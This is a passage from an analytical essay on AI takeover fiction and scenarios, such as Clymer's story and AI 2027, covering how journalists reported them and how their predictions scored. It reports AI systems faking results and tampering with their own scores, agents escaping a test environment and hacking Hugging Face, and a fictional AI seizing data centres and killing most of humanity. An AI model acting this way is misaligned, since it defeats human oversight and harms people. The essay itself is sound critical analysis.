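Labenz's introduction included two fair warnings, but he followed each, in the same sentence, with a reason to take the story seriously. Listeners usually take the second half of such a sentence as the point. He said that Clymer had written the story in a personal capacity, then brought up Clymer's job and the importance of Redwood. He also said that the story was a nightmare, not the scenario Clymer considers most likely, then called it "very much grounded in current AI industry realities and trends".

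Labenz also credited the story with anticipating OpenAI's report that its o3 model could complete more than 40% of recent code changes by the company's research engineers. In the story, U3 begins to change how OpenMind's technical staff work during 2025. Whether or not the comparison is sound, it encourages listeners to think of the story as a forecast that has started to come true.

Just before the reading, Labenz promised an account of how a takeover "might realistically unfold within just the next 2 years". About a minute later, Clymer explains, through the copy of his voice, that he doesn't expect AI to progress this fast. But a different synthetic voice reads most of the story itself, which helps listeners hear where Clymer stops speaking for himself.

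They may still have trouble telling the interview from the story, because the two share material. A few minutes after Clymer tells Petersson about the "secret sauce" and the rising cost of training runs, the narrator describes OpenMind's researchers finding "the secret sauce" and spending first $10 million and then $100 million on a run. Clymer's interview remarks reflect an understanding of the real industry, while the narrator's account is part of an invented plot. Someone who remembers the figures a month later is unlikely to remember whether they came from the interview or the story.

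Petersson's questions also moved from the plot to the real world, and so did Clymer's answers. When Petersson asked when the public would notice that something was wrong, Clymer answered from the story, in which a whistleblower's claims make the news. Petersson then asked whether the public would really find out from a whistleblower, and Clymer replied with a forecast. He expected whistleblowers to come forward but doubted that they would change much if they only said they were scared. He thought a report that AI agents had taken over a company's research computers would alarm people far more.

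The biggest change came when Petersson asked about the company in the story. He told Clymer that it "is OpenAI for you" and that "you predict OpenAI". He contrasted this with Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which he said had named no real companies because its events were too far away to predict. Clymer didn't point out that his story hadn't named a real company either. He answered that OpenAI was quite likely to be first if AI became broadly competitive with humans by the end of the year, and added, "Can't give you any more details. Sorry."

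Clymer may only have meant that he had nothing more to say, but a listener could easily conclude that he was keeping a secret and treat the story as an insider forecast. Clymer didn't work at OpenAI, and the sources he cited for his views on the pace of progress were public.

Petersson read the story carefully. He suggested that its weapon might have a 5% chance of being the one an AI would use, and that other possibilities with similar chances would add up, which is a sensible way to treat an invented detail. At the end, he said he hoped Clymer was wrong, and when Clymer started to clarify, Petersson agreed that Clymer had been clear from the beginning. He understood the disclaimer but still asked many of the questions he would have asked a forecaster.

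### Shorter descriptions

Written descriptions have less room for warnings. An online bibliography lists the story under its LessWrong title, as Clymer (2025), *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, with an abstract labelled as AI-generated. The abstract first describes the work as an outline of "a plausible near-term AI takeover scenario", then recounts the plot in the present tense, from the first computer-using models to the survivors' confinement. It omits the words "story" and "fiction", as well as Clymer's denial that he was making a prediction. Someone scanning the bibliography for research on AI takeover could mistake the entry for a technical report.

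Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, also interviewed Clymer about how governments and AI companies might fail under pressure from advanced AI. The notes for the episode, *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, list the story as an "essay" that came up in the conversation. The table compares the descriptions.

| Description | Identified as fiction? | Limit on reading it as a forecast | Called plausible? | Clymer's work |
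|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer's own preface | Yes | "Not a prediction" | Yes | AI safety researcher |
| Labenz's spoken introduction | Yes | Not what Clymer thinks most likely | Yes | Redwood, with praise |
| Written summary of Labenz's episode | Yes | None | Yes | Redwood |
| Abstract in the bibliography | No | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Faggella's episode notes | No | None | No | Redwood, formerly METR |

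Descriptions of the story kept "plausible" longer than "not a prediction", probably because a single adjective fits into any summary. "Plausible" is also the vaguer of the two, and none of the shorter descriptions includes the numbers Clymer gave in the interview.

Faggella's notes also add to Clymer's authority by mentioning that he used to work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and by praising him for offering "hard-won insight from years near the edge" instead of easy predictions. Clymer had told Petersson that he was 22, and that two years earlier he had been planning to do maths or perhaps start a company. "Years" is accurate, but many people would imagine a longer career. The praise also makes it harder to disagree with him, because it is less clear what would count against an insight than against a prediction.

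### Praise for Ngo's stories

The publisher describes Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* as science fiction "from leading AI researcher Richard Ngo". Above the description is praise from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whom the publisher bills as "Creator of ChatGPT", although he didn't build it alone. Schulman wrote that the stories pushed him to think bigger and were "grounded in real ideas about the future". He didn't say that he expected any of them to happen, but a shopper who sees the two men's credentials could reasonably suppose that the book reveals what AI companies expect.

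The novelist Hannu Rajaniemi, who wrote *The Quantum Thief*, made the strongest claim about Ngo's inside knowledge, praising Ngo as a gifted writer with "direct experience of frontier models' internals". That description fits Ngo's earlier job as an engineer on DeepMind's safety team better than the later one in governance at OpenAI. In *Book Announcement*, Ngo instead described the stories as connected by people's struggle to hold on to their identities, a theme readers can think about without knowing how a model works inside.

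In *The Gentle Romance Book Review*, the blogger simplythought treats the stories as a range of possibilities, mostly realistic and some allegorical, rather than as literal predictions. But the review also recommends the book to people outside AI as a way to learn "what kind of world people inside the space think is coming", and ends by praising it for shaping readers' expectations of the next few decades in a way that helps them prepare. Readers who follow that advice will use the stories much as they would use a forecast, even though they agree that the stories aren't forecasts.

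The reviewer had also agreed with Ngo before opening the book. The stories closely matched expectations that the reviewer had struggled to put into words but found obvious, such as that people will copy and merge their minds and that most experience will take place in simulations. This agreement is weak evidence that either of them is right, because both may have picked up these ideas from the same community. The stories also can't show what "people inside the space" believe, because one author wrote all 22 and AI researchers disagree about much less exotic questions than whether minds will merge.

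The reviewer had a better reason for praising the engineering in two favourite stories, which was that their figures "add up correctly". "Tinker" is about an AI that designs computer chips from proteins and carbon nanotubes, and "Succession" is told by a self-copying probe that is colonising a distant galaxy. Readers can check the figures without trusting Ngo, but correct figures for a probe's journey show only that the journey is possible, not that anyone will launch the probe.

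Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, also liked the technical side. In Recomendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book*, he praised the "technically plausible scenarios" and very consistent worlds, and said he had found more insights per page than in any other book in a long while. His short recommendation doesn't mention Ngo's career. The book reminded him of the science-fiction anthologies he read growing up, so he seems to have judged it by the standards of the genre.

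Deane Barker read Ngo's book because of Kelly's recommendation and gave up about three-quarters of the way through. Barker thought Ngo was "kind of an industry analyst" rather than a typical novelist, and had expected a package of insights. Ngo's stories often begin in the middle of events and leave readers to work out what is going on, which is common in literary science fiction but would be maddening in an analyst's report. Barker understood perhaps one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents.

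Barker felt "dumb" and disappointed, apparently in himself more than in the book. Some readers blame themselves whenever they don't understand a difficult book, so his reaction may have had nothing to do with Ngo's job. But readers who think an author is an expert have an extra reason to assume the book contains insights they missed. If they do assume this, authority can protect a story from criticism even when it doesn't make the story more convincing.

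### *Red Heart* and Tech Tales

Harms promoted *Red Heart* partly by citing his own work. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, posted under his online name, raelifin, he wrote that as an alignment researcher he couldn't write about AGI without including the latest alignment theory and some of his own research. He also promised that the novel obeys the laws of "physics, psychology, and geopolitics". His job gives readers a good reason to trust him on the alignment theory, but not on the geopolitics.

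The publicity puts less emphasis on this distinction. The description on NetGalley, where publishers offer early copies to reviewers, calls Harms "a leading voice in AI research". Xerxes Dotiwalla, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, praises the book's realistic treatment of alignment and geopolitics. Dotiwalla adds that AGI will soon transform the world and that the novel "gives us a glimpse of how". A "Senior AI Executive" called Zhang San vouches for its portrait of AI in China. Zhang San is the usual Chinese placeholder name, like John Doe in English, so this may be a pseudonym, in which case readers would have to trust the job title without being able to check it.

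Labenz, Schulman and the people quoted about *Red Heart* all used the word "grounded". This doesn't commit them to a prediction, because a story can be grounded in real research and still describe events that will never happen. Dotiwalla went further by describing a glimpse of how AGI will transform the world, which implies that the fiction shows the real future.

Independent reviewers were more divided about how seriously to take the novel. Lunt called it a "realistic and interesting AI doomsday scenario". Bayesian Investor compared it to the early James Bond films, but found it more intellectually sophisticated. The same reviewer said Harms paid careful attention to AI issues that are likely to matter soon, but mostly put a good story ahead of serious analysis. That criticism is useful to anyone who has read only the publicity, though putting the story first is reasonable in a thriller.

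In *A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms*, a friend of Harms spot-checked some of the novel's cultural material because Harms isn't culturally Chinese, and everything checked looked valid. One character, for example, justifies himself by citing the Rectification of Names, a Confucian doctrine. The reviewer also wrote that the story's central dynamic, in which well-meaning people are strained by too many competing pressures, "is happening in real life". This modest claim could be true even if China never starts a project like the one in the novel, and readers don't need Harms's expertise to recognise the dynamic.

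Clark's Tech Tales reach subscribers without a publisher or host, but they appear in a newsletter that is mostly about real research. In *Import AI 441* (2026), for example, Clark discusses a paper by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, and credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than a single independent agent. Subscribers are used to Clark judging who was right about the future, and may extend some of their trust in those judgments to his fiction.

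### A popular story by joec

A story can also do well without a credential attached. On 17 October 2026, LessWrong published *I Did This Without Your Knowledge*, by joec (2026). The narrator, a teenager named Seth who is dreading his college applications, finds a message on his phone from an AI that controls every internet-connected device on Earth. It tells him that his family is safe, that it can make anyone unconscious, and that it will pay high wages for human labour, then admits that it has just described a threat.

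The byline is a username, with no job or employer listed. The story carries the site's "Fiction" tag and begins without a preface. It soon had 65 comments and a score of 682. A month earlier, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) had posted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on the same site to mark the anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book. A saved copy of that post shows a lower score, 526, although its authors are far better known.

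The scores can only be compared roughly, because one post is a story that takes about 55 minutes to read and the other is a nine-minute review of the year, and because LessWrong gives more weight to votes from established members. Regular users may also know who joec is, and joec may work in AI safety. But readers can value a story like this without seeing a credential. LessWrong's members are also an easy audience in one respect, since many of them already take the idea of an AI takeover seriously. The people Clymer wanted to reach think the idea is insane, and an expert's name might matter much more to them.

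A high score also doesn't show that readers think a story's events will happen. People vote for stories because they are moving, funny or well written, and someone could vote for joec's story without thinking an AI will ever take over their phone.

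## How do journalists report scenarios by former lab staff?

Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote about *AI 2027* the week it came out, in a column that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He began with Chinese spies stealing America's AI secrets and engineers finding that their models had started to deceive them, and wrote that these "aren't scenes from a sci-fi screenplay". Several paragraphs later, he called the work "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction" that used its authors' best guesses as plot points. This is still one of the better short descriptions because it makes clear that the events are invented and that the authors mean them seriously, while most later reports conveyed only one of these points.

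Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and wished people would take it less seriously. The Week, in *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, later quoted his words "scary and vivid" but applied them to a "forecast", while Marcus had written "manifesto". Readers of that summary would think one of the scenario's harshest critics considered it a forecast. A reviewer for Inference Magazine thought people could read *AI 2027* as either a scenario forecast or speculative fiction, and recommended both readings.

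Other journalists repeated the forecast and made it sound more academic. In May, Douthat's *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025) gave New York Times newsletter readers three reasons to take a "radical forecast" seriously. In August, BBC World Service's eight-minute video *AI2027* (2025) described the scenario as "a research paper predicting that artificial intelligence will go rogue in 2027". Three days later, Kanchwala's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?* (2025) retold the video for India's Free Press Journal, under a headline promising footage of "exactly how it will happen". The BBC had made that footage with AI tools.

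In January 2026 the science blog NeuroLogica described a "paper" by AI experts that "explores (or 'predicts')" an AI explosion ending in human extinction. The blogger concluded that the authors weren't necessarily making a hard prediction. He also called the story a "sci-fi worst-case scenario", although the authors thought the darker of its two endings was more likely.

"Research paper" is the most misleading of these labels. People expect a paper to report findings and often assume that other researchers have checked them. The main text of *AI 2027* is a story on a website, accompanied by research supplements.

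### Seven reports compared

The table adds three later reports: Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a Guardian article that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* (2026), from Perfil in Argentina. It covers the Roose and Guardian articles in full, but only the headline, summary or opening of the others, which is as far as many people read.

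| Report | Label | Caveats | Authors described as | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, reprinted by The Star | "Rigorously researched science fiction" | Roose's own doubts, but nothing about longer medians | Led by a former OpenAI researcher | 70% for AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity |
| Douthat | "Forecast" | Two possible futures | AI researcher and collaborators | None |
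| BBC World Service | "Research paper", then "scenario" | People debate its likelihood | "Influential AI experts" | None |
| Kanchwala | "Research paper" | Opinion is divided | Not described | None |
| Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* | "Document" | None | Former OpenAI employee and peers | None |
| Guardian, reprinted by the Irish Examiner | "Scenario" | 2027 was a "most likely" guess, and some authors had longer timelines | Led by a former OpenAI employee | None |
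| Perfil | "Scenario" and "projection" | Says what "could" happen | Researchers | None |

Only Roose gave a probability. Kokotajlo had told him the year before that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. That figure covers many events besides those in *AI 2027*, so readers could easily mistake it for the probability of the scenario, as Petersson did with Clymer's 40%.

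The reports also disagreed about when everyone dies. In the scenario's darker ending, it happens in 2030, as the Guardian reported. Inc. said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, which is before the AIs in the story become superintelligent. The BBC's narrator said "within five years", but its written description said within a decade. Kanchwala wrote "by 2037", apparently by adding the BBC's decade to 2027. NeuroLogica put it in the mid-2030s. The exact year matters little, since the team hadn't thought hard about it, but anyone who had read the ending would have known it.

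Longer reports sometimes included a caveat and still got something wrong. Digital Journal quoted the authors' comparison of their "impossible task" to predicting a third world war, but then described OpenBrain as an AI system rather than the company that builds the AI systems. eWeek wrote in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that 2027 had never been a certainty, only a "central estimate". That sounds like the authors' median, but 2027 was their mode.

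In China, calling the scenario fiction may have helped a blogger avoid censorship. Researchers who examined nine early Chinese-language posts and articles found that many left out the story's conflict between the United States and China. An article carried by two mainstream outlets, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline with every mention of China removed. A blogger who called the scenario "a science fiction article" retold it much more faithfully, including the theft of an American model. The researchers thought the fiction label had let the blogger discuss sensitive subjects, but the post had only 24 views when they checked, so censors may not have noticed it.

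### Why it looked like a forecast

AI 2027 gave journalists good reason to write "forecast". The authors' description of the website, which search engines and link previews can display, is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast". On the opening page, AI Futures Project introduces the authors before the story starts, citing Kokotajlo's place on a TIME100 list and earlier predictions that "held up well", and Lifland's first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommends the work there as a "scenario-type prediction", then adds that nobody has a crystal ball. A panel of figures beside the text changes as readers scroll.

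Roose mentioned that when Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to build AGI might unfold. That work was very similar to writing *AI 2027*, so it is a better reason to listen to him than the company's name. Most of the other news reports gave only the company's name or called the authors experts.

Much of the scenario's thriller style came from Alexander. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and probably contributed greatly to its success. The authors joke on the website that he wrote the fun parts of the story and they wrote the boring parts.

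Marcus thought that *AI 2027* was persuasive mostly because of its narrative technique. He compared it to the work of Michael Crichton, a novelist known for thrillers with a scientific air, and pointed to its interactive graphs and numerous citations. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he also looked for literary devices that hid gaps in the argument. For example, he wanted to know how Agent-3, one of the story's more advanced AIs, had been built, but found a scene in which the President and his advisers have already seen it in a briefing. He also noticed that the language shifts from neutral to emotional, with AIs described in increasingly human terms.

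These devices can make readers less likely to notice a gap, and in Green and Brock's study, students who were more absorbed circled fewer false notes. But good writing doesn't make a forecast wrong, and a dull report that failed to explain Agent-3 would have the same gap.

Marcus's best example comes from the technical appendix, which he called thoughtful. It opens with a graph of when three forecasters (one of them a team) expected AI to become superhuman at coding. All three thought it might happen much later, even after 2050, and only one put the chance of it happening by 2027 as high as 50%. In the story, the superhuman coder simply arrives, so readers have to open the appendix to learn how unsure the forecasters were. The people who most need to know that are probably the least likely to open it.

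A computational physicist who posted a long critique on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that *AI 2027* went viral because it combined a compelling story with "seemingly-rigorous research". The physicist then examined the forecast of when AI would become superhuman at coding. One version of it assumes that the length of task an AI can complete doubles in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. However many doublings there are, their total time can never exceed

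4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the task length becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would be a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

The authors used several curves and methods, and gave this curve roughly 40% of the weight within its method. In reply to an earlier critic, AI Futures Project admitted that its version was "quick-and-dirty". But it argued that nobody should apply the curve to such a weak AI, because the trend wouldn't hold there. It also said it had relied more on another method. Lifland told AXRP that the physicist had made some good points, which led the team to adjust the model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of work.

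The date in the story came before the charts, code and appendices. Few reporters would have time to find a problem like this. They could see that the supporting material existed, and might reasonably conclude that the date came from it.

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by the team's count. Team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show as well as the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. People who made another popular video about the scenario partly credited its form, because viewers will keep watching a story.

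Accounts of whether US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario vary in strength. Marcus wrote under his headline that Vance had "read it", but wrote in his first paragraph that Vance "claims to have read it". The Guardian reported only that Vance "appeared to reference" it while discussing competition with China in a May 2025 interview. Each account is evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but none shows that Vance believed it.

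### The January 2026 corrections

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project had just published a new forecasting model, and according to the Guardian the new date for superintelligence was 2034. A reader who compared that date with the title of *AI 2027* would think he had moved his forecast by seven years.

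The team replied with a list of errors by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. AI Futures Project said that four of the five had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings, which is a different kind of number. It said the same four had also attributed the model's default results to Kokotajlo, but they came from Lifland's settings. The table shows how far each man's median date for AGI had moved.

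| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

(The changes count a bare year as the middle of that year, as the team does.)

The second error shows that reporters may credit a forecast to the person with more authority. The website stated that the default settings were those of Lifland, whose main qualification was forecasting. Lifland told AXRP that journalists still attributed them to Kokotajlo, the former insider, and he thought this was because Kokotajlo is better known. The team gave up on correcting the impression and changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

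The team's complaints were partly unfair. It accused the Guardian of implying that the authors were confident about 2027, but the version of the article reprinted in the Irish Examiner includes the "most likely" caveat and mentions that some authors had longer timelines.

### Reporting a forecast as a forecast

Journalists who called *AI 2027* a forecast described it as its authors intended. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it wasn't "just, like, a story that we made up to be interesting". He said the team had written its best guess at the most likely continuation at each point in the story. Clymer took the opposite position in the preface to his own story, so "forecast" would misrepresent that story but is accurate for *AI 2027*. If anything, Marcus was further from the authors' intention when he called *AI 2027* fiction, although he meant that as a judgment of its quality.

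Kokotajlo also contributed to the confusion about the year. He later wrote that he had told Roose 2027 was his most likely year but no longer his median. Yet Roose's column quotes him predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Printing that quote is fair reporting. Kokotajlo was more careful in his interview with Douthat a few weeks later. He broke off to say that the scenario was one best guess among many possibilities and that he now thought 2028 was more likely.

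The clearer mistakes were omissions of a choice or a doubt that the authors had included. The BBC's description and Inc.'s opening mention only extinction, although *AI 2027* has a second ending in which people survive. Mentioning it would have shown readers that the authors think the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do.

### Warnings without a story

In September 2026, researchers from the labs began giving similar warnings without fiction. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), a commentary for Fortune,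 that the post had over 150 million views two days later. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Others followed within a week. Bilal Chughtai, who had just left Google DeepMind, wrote that humanity might be running out of time. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI guessed that an unrestrained AI would build so much industry that people could no longer live on Earth. Wright reported both warnings for Gizmodo in *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (2026).

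Forlini's objection to Coxon was nearly the reverse of Marcus's objection to *AI 2027*. She found the post too vague, with no proof and no examples that the public or regulators could act on. She wanted emails, screenshots and accounts of particular decisions, the kind of evidence a former employee might have but a novelist wouldn't. The journalist Ian Krietzberg also pointed out that Coxon hadn't revealed any non-public information about either company.

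Coxon's job supports the part of his claim about what people at AI companies believe. He has worked at two of them, so he is well placed to know, especially when a senior colleague confirms it in public. His job doesn't show that those people are right. This distinction is lost in Forlini's headline, where Coxon simply claims that AI could kill us all by 2030. He gave up his Anthropic shares, which, like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement, is good evidence that he meant what he said.

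Coxon hadn't described how the killing would happen, so journalists supplied the details. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), listed general routes such as engineered weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It told readers that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and quoted estimates as high as 99.99%. Perfil used *AI 2027* instead. Its summary begins with the resignation of Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, and says that his warning has brought the scenario back into discussion. Readers could easily conclude that Coxon had endorsed the scenario, or at least that Anthropic's staff expect something like it.

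### Calling a warning a story

Several critics described the new warnings as stories, but they meant different things by it. Newport meant that the warnings were false. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argued that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. In his view, the idea that AI will improve itself lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without facing the technical details. His short post gives little evidence for this technical judgement. He still wanted governments to intervene, because he thought the pursuit of superintelligence had made the labs reckless.

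Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), was more concerned with who tells the story. He argued in Prospect that the AI industry had imposed it on everyone else, drawing on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines. He said reporters had hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Merchant, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), also asked whom the stories serve, and thought this one positioned Anthropic and OpenAI to make enormous profits, though that doesn't make the story false.

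Years of fiction and scenarios may have made such dismissals easier. Critics certainly dismissed the works themselves as fiction. Marcus called parts of *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and the Guardian was still repeating the phrase in January 2026. The Russian ambassador in Geneva had made the same complaint about *Slaughterbots*. Wright's article is a milder example, in which he compared a real warning to an imaginary one. He likened Selsam's fear to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and called the fear unsettling but not new.

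There are also good reasons to doubt it. Yudkowsky complained in 2007, well before most of this fiction existed, that people answered him by bringing up *The Terminator*. Newport traced the idea of self-improving AI to the 1960s and didn't mention any story by a researcher. Ball thought the long history of stories had instead prepared the public to believe. He cited an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Merchant's title also implies that the warnings were doing well.

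Both effects could be real, since a story might give sceptics a convenient label and give other readers a memorable picture. The events of that summer make both harder to detect. Forlini thought Coxon's post spread partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Someone could test the idea by having some people read a story like Clymer's before showing everyone Coxon's post, then counting how many call the post science fiction. Critics called Coxon's warning a story even though he had invented no characters, companies or dates, so researchers can't count on avoiding that charge by giving up fiction.

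## Have the stories come true, and does that make them more credible?

In Clymer's story, AI writes almost all of OpenMind's code by October 2025. Anthropic later reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Admirers could call the prediction strikingly accurate for a story about an invented company, and critics could say it was off by as much as 11 months. Both could defend their verdicts because neither had to decide in advance what would count as accurate.

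### How to score a story

A fair scorer first lists the story's dated, checkable claims, ideally before looking at any outcomes, and decides what will count as right, partly right or wrong. Every claim then stays on the list, because keeping only the hits would make the story look more accurate than it was. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does this with its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

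Vague predictions are hard to judge later. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) admits that the case turned out to be more ambiguous. It helps to write down in advance what would change a verdict, as a forum member did in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's essays. It also helps to predict intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the company for naming no earlier milestones that people could check.

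Judging a correct prediction also requires a baseline, because some predictions are easy. The simplest baseline is trend extrapolation, which assumes that whatever has been growing will keep growing at the same rate. An author whose predictions are no more accurate than that hasn't shown special insight.

### Clymer's story in December 2026

Anyone scoring Clymer's story now already knows most of the outcomes, so the best remaining safeguard is to take claims from the whole story and score them all by the same rule. In the table, a claim is right if it came true within three months of its date. It is partly right if it came true within a year, or if only part of it came true. The table leaves out the story's politics and any claim that can't be checked without a survey or a company's private accounts, such as the claim that 15% of Californians have seen a humanoid robot by August 2026.

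| Kind | Claim | Date in the story | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI writes almost all of the leading lab's code | October 2025 | Over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Partly right |
| Capability | AI does research 10 to 100 times as fast as human experts | Around the start of 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Wrong |
| Capability | The closest US rivals are 4 months behind and a Chinese lab 7 months behind | Late 2025 | US rivals 0–2 months behind, Chinese labs about 7 | Partly right |
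| Economy | A model can replace about 20% of knowledge workers | Late 2025 | No large effect on employment by October 2026 | Wrong |
| Economy | A model can replace nearly all knowledge workers | Early 2026 | Not by November 2026 | Wrong |
| AI motives | Models fake results and tamper with their own scores | 2025 | Real models did this, as researchers already knew | Right |
| AI motives | News breaks that an AI agent has hacked another AI company | Early 2026 | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer | Partly right |
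| AI motives | The leading model secretly pursues its own goals | Late 2025 | Nobody can tell | No verdict |
| Catastrophe | The US and China go to war, and an engineered pandemic follows | Mid-2026 | Neither happened | Wrong |
| Catastrophe | 3% of humanity is alive | January 2027 | Due next month, but its causes never occurred | Wrong |

That makes one claim right, three partly right, five wrong and one without a verdict. The only clear hit was also the easiest claim.

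Of the claims that were wrong, the 20% claim is the hardest to judge because it is about what a model could do, not how many people used it. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and that large effects on employment still hadn't appeared by October 2026. Companies can be slow to adopt a tool that would save them money, but if software could have done the whole job of one knowledge worker in five, employment figures would probably have shown some effect within a year.

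The total also depends on how the scorer divides up the plot. The war, the pandemic and the deaths all follow from U3 seizing OpenMind's data centres in March 2026, so they are one miss counted twice, and a hostile scorer could raise the count further by listing each battle. Clymer doesn't seem to have worked hard on these dates. In the full text carried by Cognitive Revolution, the war starts in July 2026 and the pandemic breaks out two weeks later but is dated to June, so the two dates could not both have come true.

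Progress in the length of tasks AI can do gives a rough comparison with a baseline. In August 2025 Clymer's own employer published a forecast based on the existing trend, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). It assumes that task length doubles every 170 days, in which case AI would take four years to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, or nearly a 400-fold increase. If a month is about 167 working hours, AI must have started at about 26 minutes. Eight months later, the same trend would have reached

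26 minutes × 2^(243/170) ≈ 70 minutes

but Todd reports that AI had reached three hours by April 2026. That is about a sevenfold increase, compared with 2.7-fold on the trend. The 60-fold yearly growth that Clymer described in his interview would have given about 15-fold over eight months. So the trend was too slow by a factor of about 2.6, and Clymer's rate was too fast by a factor of about 2.2. These figures are approximate, partly because Clymer's chart used 50% reliability. But they suggest that on this measure his pace was no worse a guide than the cautious alternative.

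### Scores for *What 2026 looks like*

It is fairer to judge Kokotajlo's 2021 story by its accuracy, since he was trying to write the most realistic history he could. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (early 2025), the LessWrong contributor Jonny graded every meaningful prediction in the story's sections on 2022 to 2024.

| Year in the story | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
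|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Jonny's post gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, an adding mistake that a reader noticed.)

Over half the claims were right, although the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Jonny also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. One of the most impressive hits was Kokotajlo's prediction, written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A reader pointed to Grok 2, which took about 3 × 10²⁵.

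The misses included a claim that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 because chatbots had already found most of their users. The story also has many new chip factories relieving a shortage that year, but Jonny found only three that seemed able to make AI chips, and none that could make the most advanced kind. Jonny had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones. Kokotajlo has since agreed about one of the social claims. He had remarked that AI propaganda was less effective than feared, and he told a reader of the AI blog Second Thoughts that he was referring to the 2021 story.

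Jonny spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. Another careful scorer could easily grade a few claims differently. Jonny also compared the result with an earlier evaluation of Isaac Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness, against 1.43 for Kokotajlo's. But Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo at most three and a half, so Jonny rightly called the comparison unfair. It would be better to compare Kokotajlo's predictions with what other well-informed people expected in 2021.

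Alexander, another co-author, was more generous, writing in Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date on the essay might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. That is a fair description of a text in which 19 of 35 claims were right, but it also shows how lenient people can be when they judge a text by their general impression.

### Scores for *AI 2027*

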